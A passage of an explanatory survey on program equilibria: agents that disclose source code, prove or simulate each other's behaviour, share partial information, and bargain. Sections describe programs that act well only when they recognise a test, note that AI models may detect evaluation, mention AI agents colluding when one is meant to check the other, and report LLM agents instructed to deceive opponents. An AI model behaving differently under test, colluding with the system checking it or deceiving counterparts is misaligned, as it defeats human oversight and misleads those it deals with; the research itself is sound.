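All 61 of these splits were already equilibria when Alice and Bob just named their demands. The programs add equilibria that waste part of the pie. For example, both players could submit a program that demands 30 for each of them, leaving 40 unclaimed. Without programs, Alice would respond to Bob's demand of 30 by demanding 70. With programs, she would have to change hers to demand 70, Bob's would respond by demanding 100, and she would get 20. Disclosing whole policies thus gives the Prisoner's Dilemma a good equilibrium, which it lacked, but only adds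 more equilibria to the pie game, which already had too many.

The theorem doesn't help players choose among these equilibria, and a mismatch can leave both worse off. If Alice's program specifies a 60–40 split and Bob's an even one, the programs aren't copies of each other, so both demand 100 and each player gets 20. This can happen even if the players are generous. Suppose Alice's program specifies an even split, while Bob's specifies 55 for her and 45 for him. Demands of 50 and 45 would have left 5 unclaimed, but because the programs differ, both demand 100. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn more generally that each player may pick an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, and that the resulting combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

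Punishing an unfamiliar program by mistake also hurts the punisher more in bargaining than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the punishment is to defect, which is Alice's best response to either action by Bob. In the pie game, if Bob's program demands 50, Alice could get 50 by demanding the same, but if her program punishes him, she gets only 20. Suppose she thinks Bob will submit either the same 60–40 program as hers or a plain demand for 50. She should submit the 60–40 program only if she thinks the chance of a match is above 3/7, or about 43%.

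A milder punishment reduces this risk only a little. The proof uses the harshest punishment because it has to work in every game, but here Alice's program only needs to demand 60 whenever it meets a different program to hold Bob to 40. This avoids a fight with anyone who asks for 40 or less. If it demanded only 50, Bob could get 50 instead of 40 by submitting a program that also demands 50.

Talking beforehand may help. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with many contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think it fairly likely that the two will do so if they can talk, even though nothing they say is binding. But such talk is less useful when preferences conflict. In the pie game, each player can insist on signing only the contract that gives them 60, and they may also refuse to draw lots between the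 two contracts, like the drivers in Chicken.

Each player has a reason to publish their program first, because doing so would settle the split in their favour. If Bob can read Alice's 60–40 program before he writes his own, his best response is to copy it and accept 40.

### Exact copies are brittle

Players who agree on a target can still fail to reach it. If Alice renames a variable or adds a comment, her program behaves as before but is no longer a copy of Bob's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs then defect, and each player gets 1 instead of 3. Howard noticed that even a few extra spaces have this effect. A population of such programs would split into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against all others, despite tiny differences between them. He remarked that similar splits occur in the real world.

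Howard suggested comparing only the part of each program that plays the game. The programs could then differ in everything else, including their records of past games. He also pointed out that two different programs can be written to recognise each other. Both solutions still require an exact match with a text known in advance. Parties to a standard contract have such a text because they sign the same form, but independently built software agents may not. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds, run by AI systems, that would both gain by giving to a shared cause. Each system may contain code specific to its own fund's causes, so the two programs could differ even if both funds were willing to cooperate.

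Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof "very brittle". They study programs that run their opponents' programs, and so respond identically to any two opponents that behave identically. Such programs can ignore differences in spacing and variable names, but they need some way to avoid the endless chain of simulations that Howard described.

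## Checking a disclosed policy by proof or by simulation

To cooperate with programs other than exact copies of itself, Alice's program has to predict what Bob's program will do from the text of that program. It can search for a mathematical proof about Bob's program, or it can simulate Bob's program by running it. Bob's program may be doing the same to Alice's, so both methods need a way to avoid circularity.

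### Cooperating on proof

In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma called FairBot. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about any program as statements about numbers. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that two programs that reason about each other in this way need not be written in the same programming language.

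As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. If Bob submits FairBot, Alice can therefore get at most 3. Two FairBots are a program equilibrium if they cooperate with each other, but it is not obvious that they do. A proof about Bob's program seems to require a proof about Alice's, which requires another about Bob's, and so on without end. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of this question, and around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

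In fact both cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a formal system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true" for some statement C, then it can prove C itself. Let C be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate with each other:

1. Suppose C has a proof. With one more line, it becomes a proof that Bob's program cooperates, and likewise a proof that Alice's does.
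2. Each program then finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates, so C is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the text of the two programs, so the formal system can go through them too. It can therefore prove "if C has a proof, then C is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove C. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Löb's theorem avoids the endless chain with a sentence that refers to itself. For the FairBots, let Ψ be the sentence "If Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Suppose Ψ had a proof. The system could check that proof, combine the result with Ψ, and so prove that both programs cooperate. The programs respond to such a proof by cooperating. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is Ψ itself. This argument therefore proves Ψ, and it follows that both programs cooperate.

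Critch and colleagues concede this may be unsatisfying, because Ψ has no obvious meaning for the programs, and they conjecture that a more direct proof exists. They also describe how two organisations might use the same reasoning. Each adopts rules under which it will cooperate once it knows that the other will, and inspects the other's rules and staff. Both then sign a document predicting that they will cooperate. The document enforces nothing, but it lets each organisation know that the other will cooperate, which meets the condition in its own rules.

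The same argument applies to defection. Suppose a program defects if it finds a proof that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates. It looks friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates by default. But when two of these programs play each other, a proof that both defect would cause both to defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both programs find it and defect.

### When proofs have to be short

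A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point, so Critch and colleagues study programs that consider only proofs of at most k characters. They call the limited version of FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and an apparently friendlier program CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection".

If k is very small, these programs can't prove even simple facts. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD can't prove that a program which always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof easily.

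The limit also threatens the argument from Löb's theorem, because the proof that both programs cooperate has to fit within k characters. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem that accounts for proof length. If the system can prove that, for all large k, a proof of C within the limit would make C true, then C is true for every k above some threshold. The self-referential proof mentions k, but writing k takes only about as many symbols as k has digits, so the proof grows much more slowly than the limit and eventually fits. So for large enough k, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect.

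DUPOC also cooperates with some programs that work differently, such as one that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will too". Two copies of that program also cooperate with each other, again by Löb's theorem, even though they might seem likely to wait for each other forever.

However, searching for a proof by trying every string of characters in order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that their results don't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. That works for programs whose programmers anticipated each other, but a program that encounters unfamiliar code still has to find its own proof.

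DUPOC cooperates only with programs whose cooperation it can prove within its limit. This gives others a reason to write code that is easy to analyse, but it also means that DUPOC defects against some programs that would have cooperated. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

### A proof system that a computer has checked

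Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they left the question open. Symmetry does not prove that the two programs choose opposite actions, though they found that argument tempting. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other except in the part that checks proofs, which the swap leaves unchanged.

Duclaux and colleagues settled the question by choosing a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They measure a proof's length by its number of symbols. Swapping the two action symbols throughout any proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

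DUPOC and CUPOD can't both cooperate with each other. Swapping the actions everywhere would turn mutual cooperation into mutual defection, but it would also turn each program into the other. The match would still be between the same two programs, and one match can't have both outcomes. The same reasoning rules out mutual defection, so one program cooperates and the other defects. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. With the payoffs used here, DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0, whatever the limit k. The argument depends on the exact symmetry, and it might fail in a system where proofs about defection were slightly longer than the matching proofs about cooperation.

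Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an example that Critch and colleagues had labelled easy. In it, a program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". Critch and colleagues had said that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates, but it defects against every opponent, provided its limit is large enough. If it could prove that it will defect, it could also prove the quoted sentence, because the "if" part would be false, and so it would defect. Since a proof that it defects would make it defect, Löb's theorem implies that it does.

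Mistakes like this are a good reason to have a computer check the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, verifies every step. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. Since the kernel checks the proofs, readers do not have to trust the language models that wrote most of the code. Readers mainly have to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should. More than half of the lines go into proving that the system can verify its own proofs without the verification becoming unreasonably long. Earlier work had assumed a stronger version of this.

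The Lean code covers all 78 pairings of 12 programs, including pairings of a program with itself, and settles 69 of them. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about proving that a search has failed. Producing a proof shows that one exists, but showing that no proof of up to k symbols exists may itself take more than k symbols. Suppose Bob's program cooperates only because its own search found nothing. DUPOC has to prove that this search fails before it can conclude that Bob's program will cooperate, and nobody knows whether that proof fits within DUPOC's limit.

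This gap affects PrudentBot, a program designed by Bárász and colleagues that people might well want to use because it does better than FairBot against programs that always cooperate. FairBot cooperates with them and gets 3, while PrudentBot defects and gets 5. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second condition involves proving that a search fails. Without limits on proof length, PrudentBot can use a stronger proof system for this. Duclaux and colleagues have built a version with a length limit, but whether two copies of it cooperate depends on the unsolved problem.

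They also simulated populations playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, in which programs that earn more than average become more common. With eight programs available, every population ended in full cooperation. DUPOC was the only program present in every fully cooperative equilibrium. These results depend on which programs are available and on the assumption that proofs of failed searches do not fit within the limit. When such proofs were assumed to fit, about 96% of populations reached full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues then varied how much the programs could learn about each other.

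### Running the other program

Simulation does not require a proof or even readable code, but the programs have to avoid Howard's endless chain of simulations. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simple solution. His program cooperates with a small probability e without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action.

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program. Each simulation may start another, but at every level the program has probability e of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. The probability that the chain goes on for more than n simulations is (1 − e) to the power n + 1, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the average number of simulations is (1 − e)/e. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the program it simulated, so Alice's and Bob's programs both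 cooperate.

Whether this is an equilibrium depends on e. Suppose Bob keeps the program and Alice submits one that always defects. Bob's program cooperates with probability e and otherwise copies her defection. Alice's expected payoff is 5e + 1(1 − e), or 1 + 4e, which is no more than 3 as long as e is at most 1/2.

But Alice can do better by defecting only some of the time. If her program defects with probability q, Bob's program defects only when it runs hers and that run happens to end in defection, which has probability (1 − e)q. The run uses fresh random numbers, so Alice's program may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Averaging over the four possible outcomes, Alice gets:

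3 + (3e − 1)q − (1 − e)q²

When q is small, the last term hardly matters, so Alice gains if e is greater than 1/3. If e is at most 1/3, no value of q gives her more than 3. This holds for every program she could submit that halts and can't tell a simulation from the real game, because Bob's program responds only to how often hers defects.

| e | Average number of simulations if both use the program | Alice's payoff if she always defects | Alice's highest payoff |
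|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.4 | 3, by never defecting |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.33 | 3, by never defecting |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.02, by defecting 1/6 of the time |
| 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 3.125, by defecting half the time |

Unlike FairBot, the program sometimes cooperates with a defector, with probability e. A smaller e reduces this loss but requires more simulations.

### More players, and what shared randomness adds

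With three players, the method can fail to finish if each program needs to run both of the others. Each simulation can then start two more, and when e is small, new simulations tend to start faster than old ones finish. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the probability of ever finishing is at most e/(1 − e) when e is below 1/2. If e is 0.1, the programs run forever at least about 89% of the time.

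Their solution uses a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 that all the programs can read:

1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below e. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, the program chooses its action immediately.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence. It removes between 1 and T numbers from the front, so that the programs it runs have lower counts.
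4. It treats the results as the history of T earlier rounds, and chooses its action as a player in a repeated game would.

Because the programs share the sequence, they use the same T, and the simulations go at most T levels deep. A simulated program can't detect that it is in a simulation, so it is like a player in a repeated game who doesn't know whether the current round is the last. The programs can therefore punish a deviation in one simulated round by their actions in later ones. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and the programs have to store and reuse the results, because otherwise the average running time can be infinite.

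Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for any number of players when the programs share a random sequence. If a lottery over outcomes gives every player an average payoff strictly above their threat point, these programs can produce those payoffs in equilibrium, provided e is small enough. For example, in the earlier game where Alice and Bob can each fight or give way, the shared sequence can serve as the coin that decides who gives way.

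Without shared randomness, each program draws its own T, and players who need to punish together may fail to do so. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14, unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. If all three run, the third gets nothing. Suppose the first pirate's program runs off with probability 3/4, in a way that makes all the simulations within another program give the same result. Each of the other two then sees the theft in simulation at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, so the first pirate averages 10.75 instead of 10. The other two can't solve this by running off with the gold themselves as punishment. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that rely only on simulation can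 sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness.

They also give general conditions for what their own programs can achieve without it. If a player deviates from the plan with probability q, each of the others can respond with probability at most q, and these responses are independent of each other and of whether the player really deviates. The plan can't be an equilibrium if some deviation benefits the player whatever punishment the others choose. It can be one if the others have punishments that make every deviation lower the player's payoff in proportion to q. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects with probability q gets at best 3 − q − q² as e approaches zero, so defecting lowers the player's payoff and mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium.

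More varied programs can do somewhat better. Suppose Alice has 3 dollars, which she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends the money, it doubles to 6, and Bob can either keep it all or return 4 and keep 2. If Alice's program runs Bob's once and sends the money only if his program returns 4, Bob does best by keeping everything a quarter of the time, which gives him 2.25 on average. If her program runs his twice and sends the money only if he returns 4 both times, the same policy gives him about 1.69, and he does best by always returning 4. Alice's program can check repeatedly here because Bob's program doesn't need to simulate hers. Researchers don't yet know which outcomes such programs can reach in general.

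### Language models reading each other's programs

Language models can predict what a program will do without proving anything or running it, though less exactly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well they do this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on programs that randomise. Step-by-step reasoning often helped a great deal, and raised Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40% to 80%.

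Newer models may well be more accurate. But these programs respond to their opponents' past moves, not their opponents' code, so the test doesn't include the circular reasoning that makes program games difficult. An error rate of 12% would also matter in a negotiation, especially if the other side wrote its code to mislead.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is that other player's colour. Each program could read its opponent's code while running. The agents rewrote their programs over ten stages, after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results. Some agents were told only to maximise their own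 payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

The deceptive agents wrote the most programs that tried to exploit a weakness, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents. All three types did best against the agents that avoided deception, which lost only a moderate amount to the others. The researchers also calculated which type would spread if agents imitated the more successful types. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable.

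These results provide only limited evidence that the models used disclosed code to make conditional commitments. The programs read their opponents' code much less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs similar to tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Such programs can sustain cooperation over ten rounds without reading any code, so the cooperation may result more from repetition than from transparency. A single-round Prisoner's Dilemma would separate the two explanations. The calculation of which types spread also compares only three kinds of agent, so it leaves open whether another program would do better.

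In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have the language model o4-mini read the other player's program and write a new program in response. The model then revises the program using error messages and the results of test games, and the players take turns doing this. The finished program doesn't read the other's code, so it can't react if the other player changes programs at the last moment. In three simple games where both players receive the same payoff, the method quickly found the best outcome. In a harder task, where two agents have to collect food together on a grid, performance varied widely and fell in the later stages. Lin and colleagues did not test a game in which the players' interests conflict, as they do in bargaining.

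## Revealing only part of a policy

Few agents will show each other their complete source code. A company may let outsiders query its AI model without releasing it, and two agents may know little about each other except that the same company built both. Duclaux and colleagues extended program games to such cases of partial transparency to find out how much each side must learn about the other before cooperation becomes possible.

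### When partial information is worthless

In their model, Alice's program receives a belief about Bob's program instead of its text. The belief is a list of probabilities over the programs Bob might have submitted. A transparency map assigns a belief to each program Bob could submit. If the map always gives probability 1 to the program Bob submitted, the result is an ordinary program game. If the map produces the same belief whatever Bob submits, Alice's program gets no information about his, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

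Between these extremes, some information makes no difference. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if she can always replace her program with one that looks the same to the other player and takes any action she likes. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the base game. (The theorem covers equilibria in which nobody randomises.)

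To see why, suppose two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Alice swaps hers for one that defects but looks the same to Bob's. His program receives the same belief, so it still cooperates, and she gets 5 instead of 3. Mutual cooperation was therefore not an equilibrium. The same argument shows that in any equilibrium of any other game, each player's action must be a best reply to the other's. Conversely, any equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium under every transparency map, because the players can submit programs that ignore the information they receive.

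In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails if even one player can change their program's action without the other player's program detecting it. If Alice can do this, she defects in every equilibrium of this kind. Bob then does best to defect too, no matter how well her program can read his.

Suppose each program learns only which company built the other. If every company sells both cooperative and uncooperative programs, Alice can defect without changing company, so Bob's program can't tell from the company's name whether hers will cooperate. But suppose one company sells only one program, which cooperates with its own copies and defects against everything else. If Alice and Bob both buy it, each gets 3. The company's name is enough to sustain cooperation in this case, because neither can defect without switching to another company, and the other's program would then defect too.

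The theorem also applies to black-box testing, in which Bob observes what Alice's program does without seeing how it works. He might put it through 1,000 practice negotiations. If the program can recognise practice, it can behave well in all of them, and in any further tests as long as it recognises them too, and still do whatever Alice likes in the real negotiation. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter opportunism only if a program can't distinguish real inputs from test inputs. They note that people who test AI systems have the same concern, because a model may be able to tell that it is being tested.

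### How much information was enough in simulations

Duclaux and colleagues then studied intermediate levels of transparency, using the eight programs from their population experiments. These include DUPOC, CUPOD, a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. Each program that responds to its opponent follows a threshold rule. It identifies which of the eight programs it would cooperate with if it knew it was facing them, and cooperates if the probability that its opponent is one of these is at least α. A higher α makes the program more cautious.

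For example, DUPOC would cooperate with three of the eight programs, including its own copy. With no information, each program has probability 1/8, so the three have a combined probability of 0.375. DUPOC therefore defects against everyone if α is 0.5, but cooperates with everyone, including the program that always defects, if α is 0.2.

The researchers built beliefs about the opponent that gave more weight to programs similar to the one it actually submitted. One version measured similarity by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently, and the other by counting the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's. They defined the level of transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 to 1. For 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution, they calculated all the equilibria and simulated populations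 in which the more successful programs spread.

With behavioural similarity and α at 0.8, every equilibrium led to mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached one. The uncertainty left at 0.48 is about the same as if three programs were equally likely. The threshold was lower for less cautious programs. With α at 0.5, it was 0.14 for behavioural similarity and 0.07 for similarity of code. With α at 1, cooperation required complete transparency.

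Below the threshold, populations almost always ended in mutual defection, although in three narrow ranges of low transparency they cycled without settling. These results assume that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the programs' limits. If these proofs do fit, populations still cooperate at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their beliefs. At any transparency above zero, the belief gives its highest probability to the program really submitted, so a program that looked only at the most likely candidate would always identify its opponent, even at a level of 0.01. The experiments show how much information these cautious programs need, but programs designed around the transparency map might need far less. Duclaux and colleagues have in mind limiting transparency to stop AI agents from colluding when one is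 supposed to check the other. Blurring the information slightly might not prevent that cooperation.

### Revealing one number

Two agents can also cooperate if they learn only how similar their policies are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which each player submits a policy, and each policy then receives a single number measuring how much the two policies differ. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that their policies came from the same code base.

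In the main example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player submits a threshold for their policy. Each policy then receives a reported difference, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. The policy cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than its own threshold.

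If Alice and Bob both choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the error never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate. Suppose Alice lowers her threshold by x, where x is at most 1/2. Her policy then cooperates with probability 1 − 2x, because her threshold has fallen by x and the gap has grown by x. Bob's policy cooperates with probability 1 − x. In this game, Bob's cooperation always adds 3 to Alice's payoff and her own defection adds 1, so her expected payoff is 3(1 − x) + 2x, or 3 − x.

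| Alice's threshold | Her policy cooperates | Bob's policy cooperates | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Bob's policy detects Alice's change imperfectly, but with these payoffs it does so well enough that she loses more than she gains. If a lone defector got 5, as in the earlier examples, Alice would get 3 + x − 2x² and would gain by lowering her threshold a little. The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a game in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3. If the errors follow a bell curve, both players choose the same threshold in equilibrium, and it is no higher than the most likely error, so each policy cooperates at most half the time.

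Revealing one number can support as many outcomes as revealing full source code, if the number is a suitable measure of the difference between the players' policies. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem using a measure that is 0 if both players submitted the intended policies and 1 otherwise. A policy that receives a 1 punishes the other player. But somebody has to design this measure for a particular outcome, so the players still have to agree on that outcome.

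More natural measures narrow the choice of equilibria. In some symmetric games, if the measure treats both players alike, tends to be lowest for copies, and gives little information about very different policies, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. This is because a player who got less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. The theorem requires each player's action to have the same effect on payoffs whatever the other does. This condition holds in the game with thresholds but not in the pie game, where a demand of 60 is worth 60 or 20 depending on the other demand, so the theorem doesn't show that similarity would lead bargainers to an even split.

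Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way. They used a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players can cooperate to any degree and have to learn how to cooperate. Each player scored −1 if both cooperated fully and −5 if both defected fully. The two networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection. A network gains nothing by cooperating if the other doesn't yet respond to similarity.

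In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against random networks. After this stage, the networks cooperated almost fully. They partly unlearned this when they trained against each other, and in 26 of the runs they settled on partial cooperation. The average final payoff across all 28 runs was −2.77, a little over halfway from full defection to full cooperation.

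### Similarity scores and language models

In that game, Alice changes the number by changing her policy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) instead gave language models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before they played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so their choices could not change the score.

They tested nine models, ten times at each score. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

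Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would choose the same action, and often assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Under that assumption, with the earlier payoffs and a probability of b, cooperating is worth 3b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if b is above 1/3. This reasoning is controversial because it treats Alice's choice as evidence about Bob's, although her choice doesn't cause his. Someone who counts only the effects of her own choice defects whatever the score.

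Even on the first view, the score has to be evidence of how the other player will act. Kundu and colleagues told the models that some scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to these scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised that they meant nothing, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. An agent that always defects is as likely as any other to match another agent's coin tosses, so anyone could use such a score to exploit these models.

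### Paying to look

Sometimes an agent can find out exactly what another will do, but only at a cost. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice decides whether to let an AI assistant manage her $100,000. Bob, who supplies the assistant, can instruct it to cooperate or to steal the money. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

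| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice expects theft and walks out. Now suppose she can pay 7 to run the assistant in a sandbox and see what it will do, and the assistant can't detect or react to this. Simulating every time wouldn't be stable, because Bob would then always supply an honest assistant, and Alice could save the 7 by trusting it blindly. But if she always did that, he would supply a thief.

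In the new equilibrium, Bob supplies a thief 7% of the time. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. A thief earns Bob 150 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates. That averages 25, the same as he earns from an honest assistant. Alice averages 16.25 whether she simulates or trusts blindly.

| Cost of simulating | Chance of a thief | Chance that Alice simulates | Alice gets | Bob gets |
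|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |

Lowering the cost of simulation reduces theft, even though Alice doesn't simulate more often. If the cost is above 20, she is better off walking out. At any positive cost, there is still an equilibrium in which Bob plans to steal and Alice walks out without simulating him.

These results assume that Alice learns what the assistant will actually do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers an assistant that uses random numbers Alice can't predict, so that simulation reveals only its probabilities. In this version of the game, cooperation gives each player 20, while theft gives Bob 100 and Alice loses 100. Suppose Bob supplies an assistant that cooperates 84% of the time. Once Alice has simulated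 it, she trusts it, because doing so gains her 0.8 on average. But this is less than the simulation cost of 2. She can foresee this, so she doesn't simulate, and walks out as before.

Simulation helps again if Alice can also trust the assistant with less money, and the assistant can't tell how much she has risked. Suppose that under partial trust, each player gains 10 if the assistant cooperates, while Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it steals. Alice prefers partial trust when the assistant cooperates less than about 88% of the time. This is worse for Bob, so he has a reason to keep the rate at 88%, where full trust is worth about 5.9 to Alice, enough to cover the cost of simulation. In equilibrium, Bob still occasionally supplies an assistant that always steals, but both players profit if simulation is cheap enough.

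Another remedy is to detect private randomness. Cooper and colleagues designed programs for players with a shared random sequence, in which simulating a program shows whether it has used private random numbers. If it has, the other programs can punish it.

### What a bargainer needs to show

A fact about Alice's policy can influence Bob if it would become false, or at least look different to him, once she changed her behaviour in the way he is worried about. In the pie game, for example, Alice might want Bob to believe that she will hold out for 60. She can convince him without revealing her whole program, by proving that it never demands less than 60. Bob then knows that any demand above 40 leads to a fight. The proof would fail for any program that concedes.

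A record of 1,000 practice negotiations in which her program held out for 60 would be much weaker evidence. If the program can tell when a negotiation is only practice, it can still settle for 50 in the real one, so Bob has little reason to give way.

Proving a minimum demand also doesn't show that Alice won't demand more. Once she has proved that she will demand at least 60, every split from 60–40 to 80–20 remains possible, and the two may still fight if she demands 70 and Bob demands 40. To assure him that demanding 40 is safe, she also has to prove that her program never demands more than 60.

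Bob may prefer to be unable to check any of this. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe games in which the ability to simulate harms the player who has it, because it lets the other player commit. In the pie game, too, Alice can claim the larger share if she knows Bob will read her program before naming his demand.

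## Revealing private information on condition

So far Alice and Bob have mostly known each other's payoffs, but bargainers often don't. Bob may be stronger than Alice thinks, or a buyer may value a house more than the seller thinks. In game theory, a player's type is the private facts about them that affect the game's payoffs.

Suppose Alice can make Bob only one offer, which must be a whole-number share of the pie of 100. If he refuses, they fight, which again destroys 60. On average, a fight leaves a weak Bob with 10 and Alice with 30, while it leaves a strong Bob with 40 and Alice with nothing. Bob knows whether he is weak or strong, but Alice knows only that he is strong with probability 20%. He accepts any offer that gives him more than he would get on average from fighting.

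If she offers 41, both types accept and she keeps 59. If she offers 11, only a weak Bob accepts, and she averages 0.8 × 89, or 71.2. She therefore offers 11, and one time in five they fight. In those cases an even split would have been better for both.

### Why asking doesn't help

War poses the same puzzle, because it is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) attributed wars between rational states mainly to private information and the inability to commit. In his model, as in Alice's case, demanding more brings a larger gain if the other side gives way but a greater risk of war.

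Alice could ask Bob whether he is strong, but a weak Bob would also say yes. Fearon shows that such cheap talk changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, at least when the side making the demand doesn't randomise. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, are more convincing because a less determined state might not want to send them, but they often create a real risk of war.

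States also have reason to hide their capabilities and plans, since an enemy who knows them may fight better. Fearon illustrates this with the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Before the war, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved.

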